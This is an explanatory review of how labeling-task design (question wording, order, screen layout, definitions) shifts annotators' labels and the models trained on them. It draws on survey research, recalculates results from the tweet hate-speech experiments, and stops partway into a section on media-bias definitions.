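# How the design of labeling tasks changes labels and the models trained on them: the experimental evidence

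## Why survey researchers expected labeling tasks to shape the labels

Data labeling, or annotation, is the work of attaching answers to examples so that a computer program can learn from them. A person called an annotator looks at each item and picks a label, such as whether a tweet is hateful, whether a photograph contains a bicycle, or which of two chatbot replies is better. Thousands of these judgments make a labeled dataset. The annotation instrument is everything the annotator reads and clicks, from the instructions to the order of the buttons. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), reports that the people who design these instruments make many decisions with little standardized guidance.

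Survey researchers have studied how the wording and order of questions affect answers since at least 1941. They found that changing a verb, or asking a different question first, could shift answers by tens of percentage points, and some came to suspect that the design of a labeling screen could affect labels in the same way. Kern and colleagues tested this in 2023 with five versions of a screen for labeling tweets. They used the term "annotation sensitivity" for the effect of data collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them.

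### From labels to models

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to new items. Its developers split the labeled dataset into training data, which is the larger part, and test data. The model outputs a probability for each training item, such as 0.7 that a tweet is hateful. The training procedure repeatedly compares these probabilities with the annotators' labels and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The developers then run the model on the test data and count how often its labels match the annotators'.

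That count measures agreement with annotators, who can be wrong. Beck gives the example of an annotator who mistakes construction vehicles in satellite images for industrial activity. The model learns the mistake, and if the test data also contain it, no performance score can reveal it.

Chatbot developers use a second kind of model, the reward model, which gives each response a score r. They use the scores to select outputs or to train another model. Annotators rarely supply the score directly. More often they see two responses, A and B, and say which is better, and the developers assume a logistic model of that choice, usually named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

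P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When A and B have equal scores, the probability that the annotator chooses A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A leads by 1 and to 0.88 if A leads by 2. Training minimizes the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A leads by 1, the pair adds 0.31 to the sum when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

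The formula has no term for how the question is asked. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B under one wording of the question and 70% do under another. The reward gap that fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 under the first wording and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 under the second. A reward model trained on the second set of choices would therefore score the same two responses about twice as far apart.

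### Labeling as a kind of survey

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, compare labeling tasks to web surveys at length. In both, a person sees a fixed stimulus and chooses from a few fixed answers. Survey methodologists divide answering into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, combining it into a judgment, and matching that judgment to one of the options. Each step can fail in labeling too. An annotator may have their own idea of what "offensive" covers, or may judge something somewhat offensive but be able to answer only yes or no.

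Labeling also differs from answering a survey. A survey asks many different questions, mostly about the respondent, and ends after the last one. Annotators answer nearly the same question repeatedly about things other than themselves, often until they choose to quit. This repetition should make boredom and shortcuts worse than in a survey, though it also gives annotators practice. Pollsters also want to know the share of a population that holds a view, whereas developers want patterns that predict labels for new items. A wording effect that would ruin a poll might therefore do a classifier little or much harm, depending on which items' labels it changes.

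### The wording of the question

Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes the founding experiment, by Donald Rugg. He asked a random half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and asked the other half whether it should forbid them. In the first half, 75% would "not allow" the speeches, but only 54% of the second half would "forbid" them.

Asking whether something should be forbidden and asking whether it should be allowed can produce inconsistent answers. In *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, Hippler and Schwarz attribute this to indifferent people, who answer "no" to either question. They supported this explanation with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* summarizes a different explanation by Chessa and Holleman, who suggest that people want more reasons before agreeing to forbid something than before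 agreeing to allow it.

The forbid/allow asymmetry is real on average but very uneven. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), a meta-analysis of all research on it since 1940, found a quite large mean effect with huge variance. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, 19% would forbid marriage between black and white Americans and 32% would not allow it, but the figures for a speech by an admitted communist were nearly equal, at 34% and 35%. Frankovic calls double-digit gaps the exception.

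Survey research suggests that annotators will not give complementary answers to "Should this post be removed?" and "Should this post stay up?", and that the gap will be widest on posts about which they have no firm view. It could not predict how wide the gap would be.

### What came before the question

In a 1948 experiment, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters, but 73% said so when the interviewer first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes this experiment and a similar one from 1947. In the 1947 experiment, support for letting labor unions contribute to political campaigns fell from 23% to 16% when the question came after one about businesses, while support for letting businesses contribute rose from 14% to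 24% when that question came after the one about unions. The usual explanation is that people who have granted or refused something to one side feel bound by a norm of evenhandedness to treat the other side the same way.

Abortion questions show a different pattern. Support for legal abortion when a married woman wants no more children was 12.6 points lower if respondents had just considered the case of a serious birth defect. Considering the married woman's case first changed support in the birth-defect case by only 1.0 point. One possible explanation is that respondents contrast the second case with the first, much as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Stark and colleagues repeated the contributions and abortion experiments, with 25,640 respondents in 12 countries overall, and found both effects wherever the conditions they had specified in advance were met. The abortion effect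 also appeared in some countries that did not meet its condition, so the evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for its explanation.

Survey methodologists use "context effect" for any change in a judgment that comes from what the person saw or answered before. In labeling, answering a question about offensive language may change the answer to the next question on the same screen, about hate speech. Earlier items may also affect later ones. A vicious tweet may make the next one seem milder (contrast) or more vicious (assimilation). Surveys show both effects. As an example of assimilation, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter mention that an unethical politician can make other politicians seem less ethical. Because the theory allows both directions, it is hard to refute with a single experiment.

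It is also uncertain how far apart two questions can be before the first stops affecting answers to the second. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, reported that the abortion effect seemed to vanish once other questions separated the two items. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, cited newer work in which the effect persisted despite several questions in between. Smith also showed that the effect can depend on how people answered the earlier question, not only on whether they were asked it. The question about Russian reporters lowered support for admitting American reporters only among people who had opposed admitting Russian ones. If labeling behaves like this, an average over all annotators will hide effects that run in opposite directions.

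### Shortcuts and the cost of an honest answer

Going through all four steps of an answer takes effort, and many people do less. Survey researchers call it satisficing when someone gives a good-enough answer instead of weighing all the options. Eye-tracking studies cited by Eckman, Plank and Kreuter show that respondents skip some of the choices in select-all-that-apply lists. Shortcuts grow more common as a questionnaire gets longer. Respondents also tend not to read instructions or click on definitions.

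Kalton and Schuman report experiments that show how much the form of a question can change the answers. Schuman and Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked others whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame. If wording had no effect, the share agreeing with the first statement should equal the share disagreeing with the second. But 59.6% agreed with the first and 43.2% disagreed with the second, a sign of acquiescence, the habit of agreeing whatever the content. In other experiments, 30% of respondents gave an opinion on proposed laws that almost none of them could have heard of. When the question included an explicit "no opinion" option, 10% or less did.

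Some suspected shortcuts have smaller effects. People who read a list of answers lean slightly toward the first, and in one set of spoken questions the first option had an advantage of around 2%. In other spoken questions the last option gains, and it gains more when the question encourages people to hear every choice before answering, according to *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*.

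A labeling screen that asks for all applicable labels at once should therefore collect fewer of them than a series of separate yes/no questions, though the separate questions also encourage annotators to say yes regardless of content. Annotators who must choose between two equally good chatbot replies will pick one even if they have no preference. In a reward model based on the logistic model, random choices shrink the estimated gap between replies. If 80% of attentive annotators prefer reply A and one annotator in five clicks at random, the recorded share for A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. The fitted gap between the two replies' scores then shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, although A still scores higher.

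Some respondents go further and knowingly give wrong answers to save effort. The evidence comes from filter questions, which decide whether a person gets follow-ups. For example, people who say they bought a coat this year might then be asked about the price and the shop. An interviewer can ask each set of follow-ups right after its filter (the interleafed format) or ask all the filters first (the grouped format). People say yes less often in the interleafed format, as if they had learned that a yes brings more questions. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, found that the gap between the formats grew with the number of filters and the difficulty of the follow-ups, which is consistent with people learning to avoid follow-ups. Surprisingly, they found no sign that the grouped answers were more accurate.

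Acquiescence could also produce the pattern, since grouped filters might invite more careless yeses. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, tested both explanations by comparing telephone answers with administrative records. The comparison strongly supported deliberate underreporting and gave less support to acquiescence, and this time the grouped format did produce more accurate answers. However, the underreporting did not always occur.

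In a corresponding labeling task, choosing "hateful" might open a second screen about the target and the severity. Annotators would probably choose "not hateful" more often to avoid the extra questions, especially late in the session or when the second screen is hard. Fatigue alone would instead make them less careful with every answer, including "not hateful". Smith considered the survey evidence for fatigue slim, though it pointed to a slight effect.

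### Opinions and facts

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter expect task design to shift labels most when the labels record opinions. People often have no settled opinion until someone asks, so they construct one from what is available, including the question's wording, the answer options and the previous question. They have less to construct when judging whether a photograph contains a bicycle. On this view, judgments of which reply is more helpful should be among the most sensitive labels, with hate speech labels nearly as sensitive.

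Factual answers can shift too. Kalton and Schuman report a telephone experiment on family income. One version asked whether income was more than $5,000, then $7,500, and so on until the person said no; another started at $25,000 and came down until the person said yes. The share reporting $15,000 or more was 37.5% in the first version and 63.7% in the second. That shift is larger than Rugg's, even though the question has a true answer. Both versions moved people toward the answer that ended the series soonest, which looks much like the filter-question problem, although Kalton and Schuman do not make that connection. The claim that opinions shift more than facts is best read as a tendency that holds when other conditions are equal, which they seldom were in these experiments.

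Many labels also belong to neither class. Kalton and Schuman put "judgement or perceptual" questions in a separate category. These questions combine a fact with an evaluation of it, such as whether one's street is noisy. Whether a tweet is offensive seems to be this kind of question.

### What an experiment can measure

An experimenter might have two groups of annotators label the same 1,000 tweets, each group using a different version of the instrument (a condition), so that each tweet gets one label per condition. The experimenter can then look at four outcomes.

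The simplest measure is the share of tweets given each label, but the shares can be equal even when the conditions disagree on many individual tweets. If annotators in each condition label 300 of 1,000 tweets hateful, and only 200 tweets appear in both sets, the conditions disagree on 200 tweets. A difference in shares does force some disagreement, since counts of 300 and 400 mean that at least 100 tweets have different labels. But two groups using an identical instrument would also disagree on some tweets, so agreement between conditions means little unless it is compared with agreement within a condition.

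The effect of changed labels on a model's predictions depends on which items have them. A classifier has no pattern to learn from a hundred extra "hateful" labels scattered at random, and will mostly raise its probabilities a little everywhere. But if all hundred are on tweets in one dialect, it will learn to associate that dialect with the label. Schuman and Presser use the term "form-resistant correlation" for the assumption that question form shifts overall percentages but does not change the relationships between variables. Kalton and Schuman consider this assumption often reasonable but sometimes false. For example, men picked pay and advancement more than women did when respondents chose what they most wanted in a job from a list, but not when they answered in their own words. The assumption matters more for labeling than for polling because a classifier learns the relationships between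 the text and the label.

The last outcome is measured performance. Two models trained on labels from different versions of the task can disagree about many tweets and still score equally well when each is tested on labels from its own version. A model can also score lower just because its test labels came from the other version.

### The measures

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of items labeled positive in the test set that the model flags and the share of items labeled negative that it doesn't flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test tweets are labeled hateful. A model that flags 60 of them and doesn't flag 810 of the other 900 has a balanced accuracy of (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 0.75. Its plain accuracy is 0.87. A model that never flags anything has a higher plain accuracy, 0.90, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.50.

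ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks items, regardless of the cutoff. It equals the probability that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. If two hateful tweets score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the hateful tweet scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUC of 0.83. Halving all the scores leaves the AUC at 0.83, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the model now flags nothing and its balanced accuracy falls from 0.58 to 0.50. An instrument that makes annotators uniformly stricter can therefore change balanced accuracy without changing ROC-AUC.

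Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among annotators, corrected for chance. It is defined as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to items at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For example, two annotators might label ten tweets, agree that two are "hateful" and six are "not hateful", and disagree on the other two, so D_o is 0.20. Of the 20 labels, 6 are "hateful" and 14 are "not hateful", so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 6 × 14/(20 × 19) = 0.44. This is D_e, and it gives α = 0.55. If the annotators instead agree that eight tweets are "not hateful" and disagree on the other two, raw agreement is still 80%, but D_e drops to 0.19 and alpha to −0.06. A condition that changes how common a label is can therefore change alpha even when raw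 agreement stays the same.

### What random assignment adds

Two existing datasets with different instruments usually also differ in their annotators, items, dates and pay, any of which could explain a difference in labels. Rugg's split ballot avoids this problem by assigning respondents to versions at random. Apart from the version they receive, the groups then differ only by chance, and the typical size of a chance difference can be calculated. In the 1947 contributions experiment, which split 2,634 respondents into two roughly equal groups, this typical size (the standard error of the difference) was about 1.5 points. The ten-point rise in support for business contributions was nearly seven times as large.

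Randomization establishes that the version of a question affected the answers, but not why, as the abortion experiments show. For opinions, it also doesn't establish which version is better. Kalton and Schuman explain that a split ballot compares answers for consistency, and without a true value to check against, an inconsistency is only a warning. This limit applies to most preference labels, but not to tasks with a verifiable answer.

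Labeling experiments also have a statistical problem that Rugg's did not, because each annotator supplies many labels. A lenient annotator is lenient on all of them, so those labels carry less information than the same number from different people. If each annotator supplies m labels, and labels from the same annotator have correlation ρ, variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. With 50 labels per annotator and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9.

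Suppose two conditions each have 100 annotators and 5,000 labels, with 40% of the labels "hateful" in one and 43% in the other. If the labels are treated as independent, the difference is 3.0 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would report as a clear finding. After correcting for the similarity among labels from the same annotator, it is about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily occur by chance. Showing both versions to every annotator would cancel out much of the difference in personal leniency, but answering one version influences answers to the other, which is a context effect.

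## Randomized experiments on screen layout and question order

Two randomized experiments have tested whether the layout of a labeling screen changes the labels. In both, annotators labeled hate speech and offensive language in tweets. They were recruited through Prolific, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. Four researchers reported the first experiment in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022). All four also worked on the second, reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023).

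Layout changed the labels in both experiments, but the results for offensive language seem to conflict. Splitting the task over two screens lowered the share of offensive labels in the first experiment and raised it in the second. Much of this conflict may arise because a tweet could end up with only one label in the first experiment but could have both in the second.

### The 2022 experiment

*Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, a set of slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,007 annotators all labeled the same 20 tweets. The tweets came from a collection of about 25,000 that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017 for research on detecting hate speech.

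The researchers compared three layouts. In the one-screen layout, the annotator clicked the best fit among hate speech, offensive language and neither. In the hate-first layout, the annotator answered yes or no to "Does this tweet contain hate speech?" and saw a question about offensive language only after answering no. The offensive-first layout started with offensive language and asked about hate speech only after a yes. The researchers tested each layout with and without a "don't know" option, for a total of six conditions. Beck concludes that the value of that option remains unclear.

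Kern and colleagues report the resulting shares for the three layouts. The last column below is the remainder, which includes tweets that got neither label and possibly some "don't know" answers.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

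In the bottom row, the offensive column must leave out tweets that annotators went on to call hate speech. Annotators using that layout could call a tweet hate speech only if they had already called it offensive, yet the row has more hate labels than offensive ones. Adding the two columns gives the share of yes answers to the first question, 73.1%.

Both kinds of label were rarer when the offensive question came first, which doesn't fit Kern and colleagues' description of this result as the converse of the hate-first result. The description would fit if the paper had swapped the two figures by mistake, which can be checked against the public labels. Question order would then have changed the share of hate labels by 12.8 points instead of 7.3, and the total would still be 73.1%.

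Even a gap of 7.3 points is about 6.8 standard errors, far too large to be chance. This recalculation from the published shares assumes that the three layouts had equal numbers of annotators and that the shares cover all six conditions, so that each share is based on about 6,700 labels. It also uses a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.03 = 1.57, because each annotator gave 20 labels and Eckman and colleagues found that annotators explain 3% of the variability in labels.

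The experiment's main weakness is that it used only 20 tweets. Each tweet supplies 5% of the labels, so four unusual tweets could produce the whole gap if the hate share of each rose by about 37 points. Using a thousand annotators makes the result precise for these 20 tweets but provides little evidence about how well it would generalize to others.

The experiment also found that annotators whose first language wasn't English labeled significantly fewer tweets as hateful, even though the study included only US residents. Annotators labeled a middle group of tweets as hateful 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, but only 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. This 18-point contrast effect is more than twice as large as the effect of question order.

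### Answers that end the question

The two-screen layouts of 2022 differed in both the order of the questions and which answer was quickest. Annotators could finish a tweet after one question by answering yes in the hate-first layout or no in the offensive-first layout, while the other answer led to a second question. The one-screen layout is a useful baseline because every answer took one click.

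Annotators gave the quick answer more often in both the hate-first and offensive-first layouts than on one screen. They said yes to hate speech for 46.6% of tweets in the hate-first layout, against 41.3% on one screen. In the offensive-first layout, they left 26.9% of tweets without either label, against 18.7% on one screen. Survey respondents also favor the quick answer to filter questions. Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes, would explain the increase in hate labels in the hate-first layout, but it would also have raised yes answers to the offensive question, which fell.

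Question order could also change the labels that conscientious annotators give. A tweet that calmly demands the deportation of an ethnic group contains no insults or swearing, so an annotator might say that it has no offensive language and never reach the question about hate speech. In the hate-first layout, an annotator who finds a tweet vile may say yes to hate speech because it is the only negative label available at that point.

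The first few tweets could help separate the two explanations. People can't avoid a follow-up question until they have learned that it exists, so if they are avoiding effort, there should be almost no gap on the first tweet and a growing gap after that. If the gate is the cause, the gap should appear from the first tweet. Another test would be to ask both questions every time and add a tedious extra screen after one of the answers, which keeps the extra effort but removes the gate.

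### The 2023 experiment

Kern and colleagues drew 3,000 tweets from the same collection. Each tweet already had three labels from the earlier project, which they used to choose tweets with varying levels of disagreement. The earlier annotators had been unanimous on 1,075 of the tweets and had split on the other 1,925. Layout probably matters most for tweets that are hard to classify, so its effects may be larger in this sample than in a dataset of mostly clear cases.

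In November and December 2022, 917 annotators in the United States labeled up to 50 tweets each. Every tweet got three labels of each kind in every condition. The researchers randomly assigned annotators to conditions and found no meaningful demographic imbalance between the groups. All annotators first read a tutorial with definitions and examples, and could reopen the definitions at any time.

The next step depended on the condition. In condition A, annotators saw each tweet with three options (hate speech, offensive language and neither) and could select both of the first two, so each tweet took one or two clicks.

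Annotators in condition B saw each tweet twice, first with a question about hate speech and then with one about offensive language. Condition C reversed the order of the questions. Unlike in the 2022 study, annotators got the second question whatever they answered to the first, so they could not save time by choosing a particular answer.

In condition D, annotators judged the whole batch of tweets for hate speech, then went through the same tweets again and judged them for offensive language. Condition E reversed the order. Annotators in conditions B to E went through up to 100 screens, twice as many as in condition A.

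| Condition | What the annotator did | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ticked all that applied, one screen per tweet | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
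| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Condition A has the lowest share of each label. The largest gaps between conditions are 7.4 percentage points for offensive language and 6.7 for hate speech.

Kern and colleagues also took the majority label for each tweet in each condition and compared conditions using Krippendorff's alpha. For offensive language, condition A agreed least with the rest, at 0.63 to 0.66, while the other four agreed with each other at 0.70 to 0.74. If "offensive" is about as common among majority labels as among individual ones, the alpha of 0.65 between A and B means that their majority labels differed on roughly 17% of tweets, and the 0.73 between B and C means roughly 13%. For hate speech, condition E agreed least with the rest, at 0.48 to 0.51, compared with 0.54 to 0.60 among the others.

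These figures lack a baseline, because the paper doesn't report how much annotators disagreed when they used identical screens. One can roughly estimate it from the data, which include three labels per tweet in each condition, by comparing how often two annotators agree when they used the same screen and when they used different screens. If the two rates were close, most of the disagreement between conditions would be ordinary disagreement between people.

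### Why offensive labels moved in opposite directions

In a 2022 experiment, splitting the labeling task across two screens instead of one lowered the share of tweets labeled offensive but not hateful by 4.6 or 6.2 percentage points, depending on the question order. In a 2023 experiment, the same change raised the share labeled offensive by about 7 points in either order, but that share included tweets also labeled hateful. Because the two experiments measured different shares, their opposite results don't necessarily mean that the effect is unstable.

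The published shares give only a range for how many tweets in 2023 were labeled offensive only. In condition A, 51.6% of labels were offensive and 26.8% were hate speech, so the offensive-only share lies between 24.8%, if every hateful tweet was also called offensive, and 51.6%, if none was. The same reasoning gives 29.2% to 58.8% for condition B. Because these ranges overlap, splitting the screen could have lowered the offensive-only share in 2023 too. The two experiments would agree if annotators in condition A usually ticked one box, while those in condition B usually said yes to both questions about a hateful tweet. A count of tweets with both labels would show whether the experiments agree.

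Hate speech is easier to compare because the hate label meant the same thing in both experiments. Asking about it first raised hate labels by 7.3 points in 2022 and by 1.4 points in 2023. The obvious explanation for the smaller effect in 2023 is that the second question no longer depended on the first answer. That fits both explanations of the 2022 result, since always asking both questions removes both the shortcut and the gate. The experiments also used different tweets and tasks of different lengths, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A single experiment with conditional and unconditional versions of the second question would be much better evidence.

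### The reported t-values

Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference as significant, with t = 5.93. That value seems too large given their own table, which lists 9,000 hate speech judgments in condition B and 8,950 in condition C. A two-sample test that treats all the judgments as independent gives a standard error of 0.68 points and a t of about 2.1. Accounting for clustering by annotator should lower t further, because each annotator supplied about 49 judgments.

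The table below repeats this calculation for several comparisons. Its figures are all recalculated from the published shares and counts and do not appear in the paper. The first correction sets ρ, the correlation between labels from the same annotator, to the 3% annotator share from the 2022 experiment. The second uses a more pessimistic 0.1.

| Comparison | Difference in points | t, labels independent | t, ρ = 0.03 | t, ρ = 0.1 |
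|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language, B minus A | 7.2 | 9.7 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Hate speech, B minus A | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Hate speech, B minus C | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Hate speech, D minus E | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Offensive language, E minus D | 4.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

The main result, that one screen yields fewer offensive labels, still holds by a comfortable margin. So does the difference in offensive language between conditions D and E, although the paper reports a t of −10.23 for it (negative because the paper subtracts in the other direction). The effect of order on hate speech between conditions B and C no longer holds and could easily be due to chance.

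According to the paper, all its tests account for clustering within annotators. The simplest such test compares annotators' individual totals, and it seems unlikely to produce 5.93. For it to do so, the number of tweets that each annotator called hateful, out of 50, would need a standard deviation of only about one. With these shares, the standard deviation would be about three even if the labels were independent.

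The researchers may instead have compared the conditions tweet by tweet. This is legitimate because both conditions used the same tweets, and it removes the variation between obviously hateful and obviously harmless tweets. But to raise t from 2.1 to 5.93, differences between tweets would have to explain about 88% of the variation in hate labels. The true share is probably below 54%, because the alpha between the majority labels in B and C is 0.54 and individual labels are less reliable than majorities. Even 54% would raise t only to about 3, before any correction for annotators.

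A wrong sample size doesn't explain the figures either, because a single wrong count would inflate both t-values by the same factor. The reported t is 2.9 times the simple one for hate speech and 1.6 times for offensive language. Perhaps the t-values come from a more complicated model or belong to a different comparison.

The researchers have published their code, which should show where the numbers came from. Their dataset, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, has columns for the annotator, the tweet and the condition. A reanalysis could test the 1.4-point gap without any assumption about ρ. It would shuffle the condition labels "B" and "C" several thousand times among annotators who saw the same tweets, and count how often a gap of 1.4 points or more appears.

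### Ticking boxes and answering yes or no

Condition A differs from the others in response format as well as in layout. It asked annotators to tick all labels that applied, whereas the other conditions asked a yes/no question about each label. In web surveys, people generally select more items when each has its own yes/no question than when they tick items in a list. Kern and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew Research Center report on this problem, *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*.

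The tweet labels show the same pattern as the surveys. Annotators in condition A gave 78 labels of the two kinds combined per 100 tweets, compared with 87 to 91 in the other conditions. The 2022 experiment can't confirm this because annotators using its one-screen layout had to choose the single best category.

Kern and colleagues offer satisficing as one explanation. Hate speech was the first option in the list, and annotators who ticked it may have moved on without considering the next box. This alone could explain the 7.2-point gap in offensive labels between conditions A and B. The gap would disappear if about a quarter of the hate labels in condition A came from annotators who stopped there but would have said yes to a separate question about offensive language. Satisficing can't explain why condition A also had the fewest hate labels, since annotators who stop after the first box have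 already ticked hate speech. The gap in hate labels is smaller and statistically weaker, though, so it may not need much explaining.

Kern and colleagues also suggest distinction bias as an explanation, the tendency to exaggerate the difference between two things when judging them side by side. The tutorial may have strengthened this bias. It defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", which rules out giving a tweet both labels, but a few lines later it gave an example of a tweet that contains both. Annotators who see the two options together have more reason to remember the definition and choose between them, while those who get a separate question about offensive language will more naturally say yes to a racist insult. If the tutorial did contribute, part of the layout effect in this experiment comes from an ambiguous definition, and the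 effect would shrink with a clearer one.

Alternatively, the labels from condition A may be accurate, and annotators may have answered the yes/no questions with careless yeses, a tendency called acquiescence. The dataset allows a partial test because it includes 417 tweets that all three earlier annotators had called neither hateful nor offensive. If annotators said yes carelessly, they should have done so on these tweets too. If they instead skipped boxes, second labels should be missing from tweets that deserve both.

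The researchers say they should have included a sixth condition, with condition A's options in reverse order. That would show how much the first position matters, but not which format gives better labels, because there is no agreed answer to whether a tweet is hateful. The question has some practical importance, since Kern and colleagues suspect that condition A's format, which needs the fewest clicks, is the most commonly used.

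### Neighboring questions and tired annotators

The most natural prediction from survey research is a context effect, in which answering one question changes answers to the next. Conditions B and C test this directly and show almost no effect on average. Offensive labels differed by 0.3 points between the two orders, and hate labels by 1.4 points. Opposite effects on different annotators could still have cancelled out, as they did in some survey experiments.

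The distance between the questions seems to matter more than their order. The share of hate labels was 26.8% with both options on one screen, 28.9% on average with the questions on consecutive screens (B and C), and 32.6% when annotators finished one question for the whole batch before starting the other (D and E). The difference between the last two figures, 3.7 points, is 4.9 standard errors with a ρ of 0.03 and 3.2 with a ρ of 0.1. Distinction bias would produce this pattern. People who are repeatedly reminded of the milder category may reserve "hate speech" for worse tweets, and the order would matter little because after one tweet they know that both questions are coming. This interpretation is post hoc, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. Offensive labels don't show the same steady rise.

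Kern and colleagues propose that fatigue explains the results in conditions D and E, where annotators saw all their tweets a second time. Two findings support this. Both labels were less common in the second half of the task than in the first, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Labels from the second half also agreed less with those from other conditions. For hate speech, condition E had an average alpha of 0.49 with the other four conditions, which averaged 0.56 among themselves. Condition D had a smaller gap in the same direction for offensive language. Beck also reports that both labels became slightly less common over the course of the task.

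But fatigue alone can't explain the results. Annotators in conditions B and C also worked through up to 100 screens, and they answered both questions throughout, sometimes fresh and sometimes tired. Their share of hate labels was 28.9%. If fatigue were the only influence, it should lie between the 33.5% in condition D, where annotators were fresh, and the 31.8% in condition E, where they were tired.

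It is also unclear why tired people would answer no, since answering yes took the same effort. The tweets might have seemed less shocking the second time people saw them, which would look like fatigue in the totals. The position of each tweet within the task could help distinguish these explanations. Fatigue should make yes answers gradually less common during the first 50 screens and beyond, whereas repetition should cause a sudden drop at screen 51. A condition with new tweets in the second half would separate the two effects more cleanly.

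## Experiments on instructions, definitions and examples

Every annotator in the 2023 tweet experiment read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. Other studies have given annotators the same items but changed what they read about the task, such as the definition of the label, background on an item's author, or worked examples. If labels then shift, the cause may be a flaw in the instrument, or annotators may have correctly followed different rules.

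A new definition can change what a label measures (its construct). *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note about a dozen people who protested outside a high school. One protest database counts demonstrations of three or more people, while another requires at least 50. The note describes a protest under the first rule but not the second, and both labels are correct.

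A dozen protesters satisfy the three-person rule whether it is worded as "three or more participants" or "at least three people took part". If rewording the rule this way changes the label, one of the two labels is wrong, and the change is an artifact of the wording.

### Measuring both kinds of shift

Mamaev and colleagues used AI models as annotators to measure how labels shift when a definition is replaced and when it is only paraphrased. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 labeled texts under four or five competing definitions of each of six concepts, and under paraphrases of at least one definition per concept. Each model labeled the same texts under every definition, in separate prompts, so random assignment doesn't matter here.

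For protest, two competing definitions produced different labels on 39.5% to 47.1% of texts on average, depending on the model, compared with 5.6% to 12.0% for two wordings of the same definition. Competing definitions changed more labels than paraphrases did for every concept and every model. The protest figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary news because the researchers deliberately included borderline texts.

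Hate speech had the smallest gap, with 2.9% to 5.0% for competing definitions and 1.4% to 2.2% for paraphrases. But the researchers drew these texts at random, and the models labeled at most 3.3% of them hateful under any definition. That left little room for disagreement, so the small gap doesn't show that definitions of hate speech are nearly interchangeable. A much harder test would use tweets like those in the 2023 experiment, which Kern and colleagues chose partly because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

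When labels change between paraphrases, the wording may not be the cause. When the researchers gave Sonnet some of the same assassination texts and prompts again, 12.2% of its labels changed, compared with 12.1% with a paraphrase. A study of wording therefore also needs to repeat the original wording as a baseline, which the 2023 tweet experiment didn't report.

The direction of the changes can also reveal mistakes. In 2024 the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, stopped counting labor strikes and the pickets of striking workers. All three models counted a picket by dozens of striking nurses under the 2021 rules and excluded it under the 2024 rules. Gemma counted 264 texts as protests under the old rules but excluded them under the new ones, and only 10 texts moved the other way. The split was 284 to 8 for Qwen and 309 to 14 for Sonnet. If the new rules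 are stricter throughout, the few reverse changes must be mistakes, and a researcher can count them without knowing the right label for any text. With human annotators, ordinary disagreement would add changes in both directions.

### Definitions of media bias

People are harder to test this way because someone who has applied one definition may carry it over to the next. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, avoided this by randomly assigning each of 354 Americans one definition per category of bias. Each participant read six of 300 news articles and rated, from 1 to 6, how much they agreed that each article contained linguistic, gender, political and context bias.

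The definition mattered most for linguistic bias:

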